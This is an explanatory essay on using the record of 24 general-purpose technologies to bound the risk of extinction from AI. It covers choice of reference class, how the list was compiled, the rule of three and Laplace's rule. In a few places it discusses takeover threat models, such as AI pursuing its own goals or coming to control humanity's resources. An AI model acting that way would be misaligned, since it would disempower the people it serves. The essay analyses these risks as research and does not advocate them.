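# Estimating catastrophe rates from the record of general-purpose technologies

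## What a clean record of past technologies could show about a new one

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across much of the economy, that keeps improving, and that makes other inventions possible. Farming, writing, the steam engine, electricity and the computer are standard examples, and one common list has 24 entries. Several of them changed almost everything about how people live, and some helped to kill people in very large numbers, but humanity survived them all. Many people conclude from this that humanity will probably survive artificial intelligence too.

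The argument is appealing partly because a simple count of past technologies looks solid next to the other ways of estimating the risk, which are weak. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in a version since revised, collects estimates that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, several heads of AI companies put it at about 10 to 25%, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at about 10%. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus attributed about 3 percentage points of the extinction risk by 2100 to AI. These numbers rest mostly on judgment, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the people who produce them have no historical data and no standard method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) still found no consensus on best practice. Engineers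 can list the ways in which a reactor fails, but nobody can yet do the same for an AI system with general abilities.

Such a count yields a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain the idea with car insurance. To estimate one driver's chance of an accident, an insurer looks at how often similar drivers have had accidents, perhaps those in the same city, and narrows the class by age or type of car where the data allow. For familiar tasks, this method often predicts better than careful thought about the case at hand. *inside outside view*, a short guide to the debate over the method, describes an experiment in which students planned to finish an assignment well ahead of its deadline but finished,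 on average, one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they also answered, on average, one day before the deadline.

A base rate is the number of times a catastrophe happened divided by the number of trials. A trial is one unit in which the catastrophe could have happened, such as one technology or one year. The number of catastrophes depends on what one counts. Extinction means the death of every human being. A lesser catastrophe is any event beyond some chosen level of harm, such as the death of a tenth of humanity within a few years. The record is plainly clean only for extinction. At lower thresholds, wars and epidemics may count, and people disagree about which technology to blame for them.

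The distinction matters for AI because many of the people who worry about it fear outcomes that leave survivors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a usage of "doom" that covers the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilization as well as extinction. Base rates for these outcomes can differ widely. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) gathered many reference classes for AI that exceeds human abilities. His averages ranged from about 0.03% to 4% for human extinction by 2070, and from 16% to 26% for the share of humanity's present resources that such AI would come to control.

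### What the inference takes for granted

Getting from "none so far" to "probably not this time" takes several premises that the short form of the argument leaves out.

Whoever compiles the list of technologies has to fix it before looking at what each one did. Otherwise, an author can lower the estimate by leaving out nuclear weapons and adding harmless inventions such as the zip fastener, or raise it by cutting the list to a few entries. Even an honest compiler's choices affect the estimate. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could tell a story about an extinction-scale catastrophe. He estimated a 4.5% chance of extinction within ten years of a threatening invention when he counted them in broad categories, and about 0.5% when he counted them individually. His formula is 1/(2 + 2n), where n is the number of past cases. It follows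 from a common choice of prior (the distribution over possible rates that one holds before counting). With no fatal case in the record, the result depends only on the length of the list, so going from ten categories to about ninety inventions cut the estimate by a factor of eight, though the history was the same.

The outcome must be defined with equal care, by specifying the level of harm, the period in which it must occur, and a rule for attributing a disaster to a technology. The period is easy to overlook, but it matters because we can tell whether the steam engine caused extinction within fifty years of its invention, while we can't yet tell whether any technology still in use ever will.

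The trials must also be comparable and independent. They are comparable if each technology had roughly the same chance of ending humanity, which is hard to believe of writing and nuclear fission. They are independent if, given the underlying rate, knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. But computers run on electricity and the internet runs on computers, so 24 technologies may provide much less evidence than 24 independent cases would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, argued in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that a forecast from past cases needs "data that verges on i.i.d.", meaning independent and identically distributed, and that no past situation was close enough to the arrival of AI to supply such data. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the article they were discussing stated no such requirement. Insurance practice partly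 supports Hanson, since insurers make money even though drivers in one city share its weather and roads. Dependence weakens the evidence, but one can try to estimate by how much.

Finally, the new technology has to be a fair draw from the list. If 24 balls from an urn have all been white, the next ball from that urn is probably white too, but a ball from another urn could be any colour. Most of the disagreement about AI is over this premise. Earlier technologies were tools that people used, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI system might pursue its own goals, and Freitas-Groff gives this as a reason to expect more damage from it than from accidental hazards. Judging whether he is right requires evidence about AI itself, because more history of earlier technologies would not settle the question.

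Even if every premise is true, the record supports a weaker claim than the slogan. A record of 24 technologies without an extinction is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an extinction rate of up to about 12% per technology.

### Reference-class tennis

*On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes a 1949 passage in which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach describes the underlying difficulty. To find the probability of a single future event, we must first put it in a class, but any event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which one we choose.

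The best-known illustration for AI comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had written that nobody at the dawn of printing or fossil fuels foresaw what would follow, that nobody can foresee the results of AI either, and that society should go ahead. Alexander objected that ignorance of an outcome is no reason to expect a good one. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, he argued, nobody would find the uncertainty reassuring.

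Looking for a stronger version of Cowen's case, Alexander built one out of base rates. There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed humanity, so the rate is about 0%. He then built a rival. About a dozen times, an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent successor, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. That rate is about 100%. Advanced AI is a major invention, and it might also be a more intelligent successor. Contributors to the web forum LessWrong call the resulting exchange "reference class tennis": each side hits back a class that yields the answer it already favoured. Alexander's own conclusion was modest. Choosing between base rates takes an argument, and Cowen had not given one. (His own estimate at the time was a 33% chance of extinction from AI.)

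Neither class holds up very well. In Alexander's examples of succession, each species descends from the one before, and an ancestral species that gradually turns into its descendant disappears without anyone killing it. Freitas-Groff leaves such cases out, and finds it exceptionally rare for the arrival of one species to drive another to extinction. Humans are the great exception, since about half of all species of very large animals died out shortly after people reached them. The rate for this case depends on the class chosen. If the class contains humans alone, the rate is 50%. If it contains the eight living species of great ape, seven of which have caused no extinctions that Freitas-Groff knows of, the average falls to about 6%. Across some 450 species of primate, it is about 0.1%. All three figures are based on the same idea, that clever newcomers are dangerous to the species already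 there.

Most of the hundred inventions had no conceivable way of killing everyone, so the fact that they didn't is poor evidence about a technology that people fear because they can describe how it might.

Yudkowsky responded to this kind of problem by distrusting the whole exercise. In his view, people tend to pick analogies to past situations after deciding what the result ought to be. Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection informative but "not all that damning", because some reference classes are more plausible than others, the spread among them suggests a reasonable range, and the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. In his own collection, the high numbers come largely from what humans did to other animals, which is useful to know even for someone who trusts none of the figures.

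### Whether AI has a usable class at all

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, go further than Alexander. They write that extinction from AI has no reference class because it is "an event like no other". They add that how well past cases guide an estimate is a matter of degree. Past tosses of a coin are a very reliable guide to future ones. For car accidents, the choice of past data might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political upheavals are harder to estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI much harder still. They reject three classes that other people have proposed (animal extinctions, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths) because none bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

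A forecaster without past cases can sometimes use a theory instead. Astronomers, for example, can estimate how often civilization-ending asteroid impacts occur from thousands of recorded small ones, because physics links the energy of an impact to its frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which they doubt anyone can check. In a forecasting tournament on existential risk in late 2022, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an outstanding record on ordinary questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of argument changed few minds. Track records would not show who was right either. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably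 that this forecaster was worse.

Anyone who accepts this must reject the reassuring estimate as well as the alarming ones. If the industrial revolution is no guide to the risk of extinction from AI, then the fact that people survived it is not evidence that the risk is low. A reader commenting on the essay asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if the forecasts are so unreliable. Their essay contains a partial answer, that the burden of proof falls on those who want governments to limit people's freedom. That principle is defensible for lawmaking, but it gives no reason to think the risk is small.

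A rough reference class can still bound a prior, even if it can't produce a forecast. Freitas-Groff estimates the probability of extinction from AI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combines his classes. He suggests treating the result from past inventions alone as something like an upper limit, because the calculation ignores other evidence, including the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already survived.

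This range spans a factor of more than 1,600, and it covers only the averages. The rates for individual classes run from zero to 67%, so a critic who insisted on the worst class would end up far outside the range. Past inventions also set a limit for AI only if AI can be treated as a random draw from the same group. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have the stronger case on whether such estimates are precise enough for public policy. But they allow that past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative insight, and Freitas-Groff presents his figures as a starting point and invites readers to adjust them. A person who starts at 1% and one who starts at 15% can at least ask what evidence about AI should change their estimates, and by how much.

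### From the record to an estimate

The first step is to list the technologies, because every later number depends on the length of the list. For a list on which no technology caused extinction, the simplest calculation is an upper bound on the extinction rate. The next step is to choose a threshold for catastrophe. A threshold below extinction raises two awkward cases: epidemics that people caught from farm animals or carried across oceans by ship, and nuclear fission, whose worst consequences may still lie ahead. The remaining steps are to choose a unit of counting and a prior, pool evidence across kinds of technology, correct for technologies that depend on one another, and account for the fact that only survivors can do the counting. Stating these choices makes it possible to judge arguments from the record, including those in the 2026 exchange between the psychologist Steven Pinker and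 Alexander.

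## Choosing which technologies go on the list

The list of 24 technologies comes from *Economic Transformations* (2005), in which Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar tried to explain how the West became so much richer than any earlier society. They argued that a series of technological revolutions over the last 10,000 years had driven the process, and they named the technologies responsible. They chose the technologies to explain growth rather than to measure danger, which is the list's main attraction for anyone estimating risk but also causes most of its faults.

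### What makes a technology general-purpose

In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) proposed that a few key technologies drive whole eras of growth, and gave three criteria for recognising them. A general-purpose technology is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it as an input, as mines, mills and railways all used the steam engine. It has a lot of room for improvement, as computer chips have had for decades. It also brings "innovational complementarities", meaning that each advance in the technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it.

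The electric motor shows how the last criterion works. In a steam-powered factory, one central shaft drove all the machines, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand closest to it. Once each machine had its own motor, engineers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which helped lead to Ford's assembly line. The example comes from Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a later review by the three economists who wrote the book. They replace the three criteria with six characteristics:

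1. The technology develops together with others that support it. Engineers use computers to design better chips, and the chips make better computers.
2. It makes many later inventions possible. Electricity led to the refrigerator, the vacuum cleaner and the washing machine.
3. Some of those later changes transform politics and society as well as production. The three-masted sailing ship shifted Europe's trade from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic and made overseas colonies possible.
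4. It has no close substitute. Until the iron steamship arrived, nothing else could do the three-masted ship's work on the oceans.
5. It has a wide range of applications. These may be many different uses, as with electricity, or one use that most of the economy needs, as with railways.
6. It starts out crude and grows more complex. The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did in 1990, and one can argue about the years between.

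Neither a rise in productivity nor any measure of harm appears among the six.

For the fifth characteristic, Bekar and colleagues offer two definitions, and the choice between them changes the length of the list. The narrower definition requires a technology to have many uses, while the broader one requires only that most of the economy use it. They prefer the broader definition, which includes the printing press, the three-masted ship, the railway, the motor vehicle and the airplane. The narrower one would exclude these five, and presumably the iron steamship, leaving 18 entries.

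Both definitions exclude general principles, such as calculus, which help people develop technologies but are not themselves ways of making anything.

### The 24 entries

| Technology | Date |
|---|---|
| Domestication of plants | 9000–8000 BC |
| Domestication of animals | 8500–7500 BC |
| Smelting of ore | 8000–7000 BC |
| Wheel | 4000–3000 BC |
| Writing | 3400–3200 BC |
| Bronze | 2800 BC |
| Iron | 1200 BC |
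| Water wheel | early Middle Ages |
| Three-masted sailing ship | 15th century |
| Printing | 16th century |
| Steam engine | late 18th century |
| Factory system | late 18th century |
| Railway | mid 19th century |
| Iron steamship | mid 19th century |
| Internal combustion engine | late 19th century |
| Electricity | late 19th century |
| Motor vehicle | 20th century |
| Airplane | 20th century |
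| Mass production | 20th century |
| Computer | 20th century |
| Lean production | 20th century |
| Internet | 20th century |
| Biotechnology | 20th century |
| Nanotechnology | 21st century |

The dates mark roughly when a technology came to matter across the economy, which can be long after its invention. A history of invention from the George Washington Institute of Public Policy dates the printing press to 1440 and the steam engine to 1712, both well before the dates in the table. The entries average between two and three per millennium but are very unevenly spread, with eight before the 15th century and eight from the 20th century or later.

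Copies of the list differ. The version circulating among readers of Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023) has money in place of nanotechnology. In 2022, Wikipedia's article *General-purpose technology* had an "expanded list of 24 technologies" with more than 24 entries; according to a footnote, the source of the additions was unclear. Replacing nanotechnology with money keeps the total at 24 but changes the evidence behind it, because money has had thousands of years of use in which to cause harm, while nanotechnology was still largely a prediction in 2023.

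### Two or three technologies, or two dozen

Other scholars accept far fewer. Bekar and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which Uwe Cantner and Simone Vannuccini describe a camp that recognises only two or three since the industrial revolution: steam, electrification and, more doubtfully, information technology. In *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), Jovanovic and Rousseau call electricity and information technology perhaps the two most important so far. Bresnahan, by contrast, argued in 2014 for including technologies that spread through only one industry, which would make the list much longer.

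For a risk estimate, this disagreement matters far more than the one about money and nanotechnology. Cutting the list from 24 clean cases to three raises the upper bound on the extinction rate from about 12% per technology to about 63%, so the record of only three technologies provides hardly any reassurance.

Bekar and colleagues defend the long list by arguing that these technologies overlap, interact and replace one another, and that nobody could study this with only one technology per era. They add that economists have already applied the concept fruitfully to the water wheel and the internet. These are good reasons to use the long list when modelling growth, but they don't show how many separate chances of catastrophe there have been.

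In a 2011 critique, the economic historian Alexander Field doubted that general-purpose technologies form a distinct class, and asked whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing were similar enough to justify one. Bekar and colleagues treat his critique as representative of historians' objections. Field also pointed out that a technology's range of uses need not match its importance. The cotton gin had one purpose and arguably very large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but was only a small improvement on what came before.

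They reply that the pen fails the fourth test because it has close substitutes, and that their theory allows a single-purpose machine like the cotton gin to have large effects. They also agree that technologies run along a continuum from the very specific to the very general, and say that theirs are the ones at the general end. Economists routinely divide continuous ranges this way. For instance, they call some industries capital-intensive, although no particular ratio of capital to output marks where such industries begin.

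The reply works for growth theory, because a model of how such technologies spread can be useful whether there have been ten of them or thirty. It helps less with estimating a catastrophe rate, which requires dividing by the number of technologies on the list. If the class is one end of a continuum, that number depends on where an author draws the line, and the historical record doesn't determine where it should go. Field's cotton gin is also a bigger problem for estimating risk than for growth theory, because a technology with only one use can still kill a great many people.

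The boundary of the list is hard to follow in places. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), who called the book "an excellent read", asked why ships were on the list when screws, which go into almost any machine, were not, and why the wheel qualified but not the pulley, the lever or the ball-bearing. He also doubted that factory production is specific enough to count as a technique. Bekar and colleagues say that the screw has close enough substitutes to be left out, but this reason applies less clearly to the lever.

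A related difficulty is deciding how finely to divide technologies. The book lists bronze and iron separately, and does the same with the internal combustion engine and the motor vehicle it powers. But it has a single entry for electricity, which includes the dynamo, the alternator, the transformer and the transmission line. Bekar and colleagues explain that a technology is the whole evolving body of knowledge about how to do a job, so no single device should stand for it. A 2011 study by Maryann Feldman and Ji Woong Yoon divides more finely, treating recombinant DNA, one part of biotechnology, as a general-purpose technology in its own right. Dividing electricity as finely as the book divides metals would make the list longer without covering any more history.

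### Tests with patents and productivity

Economists have tried to use data rather than argument to decide which technologies count as general-purpose, but the evidence from patents and productivity statistics conflicts even for electricity, the standard example.

Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2004) used patent citations to compare electrical patents with patents in chemicals and other fields. They scored a patent as more general if later patents from a wider range of fields cited it. The electrical patents had lower generality scores, and other inventors cited them less often and stopped citing them sooner. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

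Bekar and colleagues reject this patent-citation test, mostly for good reasons. An inventor who patents a household appliance has no legal reason to cite the inventions that brought electricity into the house. Many of the chemical patents that scored well depended on electricity, and factory owners who rearranged their machines around electric motors often had nothing to patent. The citation study also left out computers and communications for lack of data. People take a technology for granted as it becomes more pervasive, so citation counts may understate the technologies the test is meant to find.

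They then make a more worrying argument, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that research can prove a technology is general-purpose but can't prove that it isn't, because further research might always find the missing characteristics. They accept that a candidate becomes "dubious" if the evidence fails to appear, and that a technology as limited as the felt-tipped pen can be ruled out. Even so, this principle makes it easier to add a technology to the list than to remove one.

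A productivity test would not reproduce the list either. According to figures that Wikipedia quotes, the steam engine added 0.34% a year to labour productivity and industrial robots added 0.36%, yet only the steam engine is among the 24. Electricity would do well on such a test. ITIF (2018), a technology think tank in Washington, cites a study that credits electricity and the internal combustion engine together with 30% of US productivity growth from 1899 to 1941. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found big effects from steam, electricity and information technology, though the first two took a long time to produce them.

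Some economists write this kind of effect into the definition. Jovanovic and Rousseau require a technology to be important enough to have "a protracted aggregate impact". Bekar and colleagues object that nobody could then ask whether general-purpose technologies always have such an impact, and they offer the laser as a counterexample. Shops, hospitals and astronomers all use lasers, and the laser has all six characteristics, but it fitted so easily into the existing economy that it caused little disruption. Their point about definitions is fair, but their example also shows that the list of 24 is incomplete even by the standards of the people who chose it, because the laser is not on it.

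### Whether AI qualifies

Most economists who have looked at AI think it qualifies or soon will. Trajtenberg, who helped introduce the concept, called AI the new general-purpose technology, or GPT, in *AI as the next GPT* (2018). More recent work focuses on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and computer code. Calvino, Haerle and Liu found in an OECD paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2025), that it appears to have all three of the original characteristics, though productivity gains may take time.

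Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, go through the criteria one at a time. On adoption, survey estimates differ widely. The US Census Bureau found about 17% of firms using some form of AI in March 2026, while the consulting firm McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. Much of the gap probably reflects who answered, since the Census Bureau surveys a representative sample in which few firms are large, and McKinsey's respondents are mostly big corporations. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it every day.

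The evidence on the other two criteria is stronger. Developers have built coding agents, robot controllers and systems that handle medical paperwork on top of generative models. As for improvement, better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Computing power also became much cheaper. A $349 graphics processor performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, while a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024. Baily and colleagues conclude that there is "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. They think it may also be an "invention in the method of invention", one that makes research more efficient, as the microscope did.

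Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, argue that economists were too quick to call AI a general-purpose technology and that it is better understood as a large technical system, meaning an interlocking network of equipment and organisations such as a power grid. Their paper predates ChatGPT, and the evidence on adoption and follow-on inventions has grown a good deal since. AI now seems to fit the three economic criteria reasonably well.

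An economist who groups AI with electricity means that the two spread, improve and lead to other inventions in similar ways. The comparison doesn't cover how either one could go wrong. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology and argues that it could also be a revolutionary one, a further category that would exclude most of the 24 entries. Trajtenberg, by contrast, draws comfort from the past, writing that dismal prophecies about great technological advances "rarely come to pass". He was writing mainly about jobs, where the history of earlier technologies is directly relevant. Extending the lesson to extinction requires assuming that technologies with similar economic effects carry similar dangers, and nobody chose the entries with that in mind.

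### A growth list as a sample for risk

A compiler's purpose affects what goes on the list. The agricultural economist Vernon Ruttan studied how public and military money pays for new technology, and his examples in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity* (2008) include space communications, vaccines, plant breeding and nuclear power. The Mercatus Center's *General-Purpose Technologies Are Key To Unleashing Economic Growth* includes fire and fossil fuels. Lipsey and colleagues started their list with farming, so they left out fire and the first sharp-edged weapons.

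The list was compiled to explain growth, so it includes only technologies that succeeded economically. Some candidates fail for reasons unrelated to danger. Hydrogen fuel cells, for example, have many of the right characteristics, but according to Bekar and colleagues, nobody has made them efficient enough to spread through the economy. Leaving out such failures removes harmless cases and makes the record without catastrophes look shorter than it is.

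Danger keeps some other technologies from becoming pervasive, because governments ban them early or users give them up after a few disasters. A list of pervasive technologies will therefore contain mostly those whose dangers people could live with. Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons, for example, into refrigerators, spray cans and foams until scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to start cutting them back. Chlorofluorocarbons might never have met all six tests, but their use stopped growing because of the harm they did. Technologies that are mainly destructive have little chance of getting onto the list, and gunpowder, nerve gas and nuclear weapons are all missing.

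Adding the missing technologies to the list would lower the estimated rate of human extinction, because none of them has caused it either. The omissions bias estimates more at lower thresholds of harm, since weapons and withdrawn chemicals have killed or injured people. Leaving them out also hides how often people had to intervene. If bans and treaties kept the record clean, that record is evidence about technologies under that kind of control, and it applies to AI only to the extent that governments and companies would act in time again.

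Choosing technologies by their success is less of a problem for some questions than for others. An estimate of the risk from an invention that has just left the laboratory needs to include technologies that failed as well. AI is already widely used, so successful technologies are a more suitable comparison for it, at least in this respect.

Another problem is that the newest entries have had little time to do harm. Ruttan cites work by the economic historian Paul David, who found that the dynamo and the computer each took about 40 years from invention to have a visible effect on productivity. Garfinkel likewise notes that the transformations these technologies bring typically unfold very gradually. Damage can also take decades to appear. People had been driving cars for most of a century before governments began to treat carbon dioxide as a serious threat. Statisticians call a case censored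 when its outcome is still open, and most of the 20th-century entries are censored to some degree. Nanotechnology, for example, is too new to count as a technology that humanity has survived.

Fixing the list before looking at outcomes requires written rules on whether to include single-use technologies and weapons, how finely to divide technologies such as electricity or metalworking, and how long a technology must have been in wide use. AI itself should stay off the list, since AI's outcome is what the list is meant to help predict.

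Lipsey and colleagues can hardly have chosen their 24 entries in 2005 to influence an argument about extinction from AI. That gives some protection against biased selection and makes their list a sensible starting point, even though it omits the laser and includes nanotechnology prematurely. Dropping nanotechnology would raise the upper bound on the extinction rate by only about half a percentage point. A more informative check is to repeat the calculation with the 18 entries that have many uses, and again with the two or three that the strictest scholars accept.

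## Calculating the upper bound when no technology has caused extinction

The observed extinction rate across 24 technologies is zero, but 24 cases are too few to be confident that the true rate is zero. The textbook margin of error doesn't help, because its formula uses the observed rate and gives a margin of zero when there have been no events. Statisticians instead calculate how high the true rate could be before seeing no extinctions in 24 technologies would be surprising.

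### From a clean record to 11.7%

Suppose that each technology independently had the same chance p of causing extinction. One technology causes no extinction with probability 1 − p, so n technologies cause none with probability (1 − p)^n. For 24 technologies, the chance of no extinction is 79% if p is 1%, 29% if p is 5%, 8% if p is 10%, and about 0.5% if p is 20%.

By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would have given the observed record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they don't reject is the 95% upper bound, which solves the equation (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives

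p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 24th root of 0.05 is about 0.883, so the bound for 24 clean technologies is 11.7%.

The rule of three is a shortcut to nearly the same answer. Cook derives it in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* by taking logarithms, which turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. A proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages can therefore put the upper bound on the share of pages with typos at 3/20, or 15%. For 24 technologies, the shortcut gives 12.5%. The 3 depends only on the confidence level. At 99% confidence it becomes 4.6, and the exact bound for 24 technologies rises to 17.5%.

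| Clean technologies | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 18 | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The shortcut fails on very short lists because they give a large bound, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p only when p is small. With two technologies it gives an impossible 150%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), a pair of letters to a statistics journal, Browne calculated that 3/n is at least 20% too high for fewer than nine trials and still 7.8% too high for twenty. He proposed 3/(n + 1.7), which gives 11.7% for 24 technologies. *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval* (Turpin, Patin and colleagues, 2023) uses an exponential that amounts to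 a bound of 1 − e^(−3/n), which gives the correct 63% even for three technologies. The exact formula can also be worked out on a calculator.

Browne's letter gives the exact formula with 0.95 where 0.05 should be. For 24 technologies, this error would produce a result of 0.2%, the rate at which a record with no extinctions is 95% likely. Statistical software can instead give 14.2%. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that programs usually leave a 2.5% chance of error at each end of an interval. With no events, the lower limit is zero and the true rate cannot fall below it, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence.

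### What the bound means

The highest rate that the record does not rule out is 11.7%. Every lower rate also survives the test, including zero, which fits best because it would have made a record without extinctions certain. In his letter, Eddings recommends comparing rates by how probable each makes the observed data. On that comparison, 24 technologies without an extinction are twenty times as probable at a rate of zero as at a rate of 11.7%.

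The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were above 11.7%, a list of 24 technologies would include no extinctions less than one time in twenty, so someone who always rejected such rates after seeing no extinctions would seldom be wrong. The 95% is not the probability that the rate is below 11.7%. Calculating that probability would also require a prior. James Hanley, a statistician who helped popularize the rule of three, still finds people misreading confidence intervals. In *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print* (2026), he urges teachers to have students ask which values could have produced the data they see.

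The method became well known through medicine. In 1983 Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published a short article called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", although a 1981 note by T. A. Louis had already addressed the same problem. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, repeat some of its examples, such as a surgeon's perfect record to date and an airline that has never had a fatality. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to keyhole surgery, where surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths. Recent statistical work builds on both articles. For example, *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) extends the problem to many unseen outcomes at once.

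### Laplace's rule and the figure of 3.8%

Someone who has to act on a single number needs an estimate, and the oldest way of getting one from a clean record comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he supposed that an unknown probability could equally well have any value from zero to one. This is the uniform prior. After n clean trials, each possible rate p gets a weight in proportion to (1 − p)^n, the probability of the record at that rate. The chance of a catastrophe in the next trial is the weighted average of p:

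∫p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] ÷ [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from zero to one. For 24 technologies the answer is 1/26, or 3.8%. With k catastrophes in n trials, the same steps give (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if one had already seen two trials, one with a catastrophe and one without.

The uniform prior also lowers the bound slightly, from about 3/n to about 3/(n + 1), as the statisticians B. D. Jovanovic and P. S. Levy showed in 1997. For 24 technologies, the exact bound becomes 11.3%, the same as the ordinary bound for 25, so the prior lowers the bound as much as adding one more technology that did not cause extinction. Someone who accepts the prior can say that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 11.3%.

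Few people should accept the uniform prior for this purpose. Before any technology has appeared, it implies a 50% chance that the first one will end humanity. Even after 24 technologies have caused no extinction, it implies a 49% chance that at least one of the next 24 will. Other priors give different answers, as do methods that don't require one. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson recommend 2/(5n) as an estimate for hospitals, which they chose to keep the largest expected error small. For 24 technologies, this gives 1.7%, less than half of Laplace's figure.

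The rule's main limitation, which Laplace recognized, is that it is meant for someone who knows only the count. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one, but added that the odds were "incomparably greater" for a person who understood what governs the days and seasons. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), many critics ignored this remark and dismissed the rule as absurd. Someone who knows how a wheel works can put the chance of wheels causing extinction far below 1/26, and knowledge of how AI systems behave could likewise justify a much higher or lower figure for AI.

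### How long a list would have to be

By the exact formula, lowering the upper bound to a rate b requires ln(0.05)/ln(1 − b) technologies, rounded up, none of which caused extinction. A bound of 1% requires 299 technologies, and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995. At two or three technologies per millennium, 299 would take at least about 100,000 years to accumulate.

Even a list of that length might include an event. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) considers a true rate of 0.5%, half the 1% upper bound that the test is meant to establish. At that rate, 299 trials would pass without an event only about 22% of the time. The true rate would have to be about 0.07% for the test to have an 80% chance of passing.

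With only 24 technologies, most of the rates that people argue about are hard to tell apart. If the extinction rate were 0.1% per technology, there would be a 98% chance of seeing no extinctions, compared with 79% if it were 1%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about 5 to 4.

The same holds for the estimates of AI risk quoted earlier, if they are treated as rates per technology. Supporting LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% would take about 30,000 technologies with no extinction. Ord's 10% is below the upper bound, so the record doesn't reject it. The record does reject 25%, the top of the range given by heads of AI companies, because at that rate the chance that none of 24 technologies would cause extinction is only about one in a thousand. But the people who gave these estimates for AI don't think that printing or the water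 wheel was equally dangerous.

Other hazards have much longer records without an extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, inferred that the risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. Their calculation has the same form as the one for technologies, but its trials are years, so it has thousands of times as many.

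### Conditions behind the formula

The derivation assumed the same rate p for every technology. If the rates differ, the bound still holds for their average, because unequal rates are less likely to produce a record with no extinctions than equal rates with the same average. The bound doesn't hold for each technology, because humanity may have survived a dangerous one by luck. For example, if 23 of the technologies had no chance of causing extinction and the other had a 50% chance, the average rate would be only about 2%, and the record would contain no extinctions half the time.

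Multiplying the chances assumes that the trials are independent. If the outcome had to be the same for all 24 technologies, they would count as one trial and the upper bound would be 95%.

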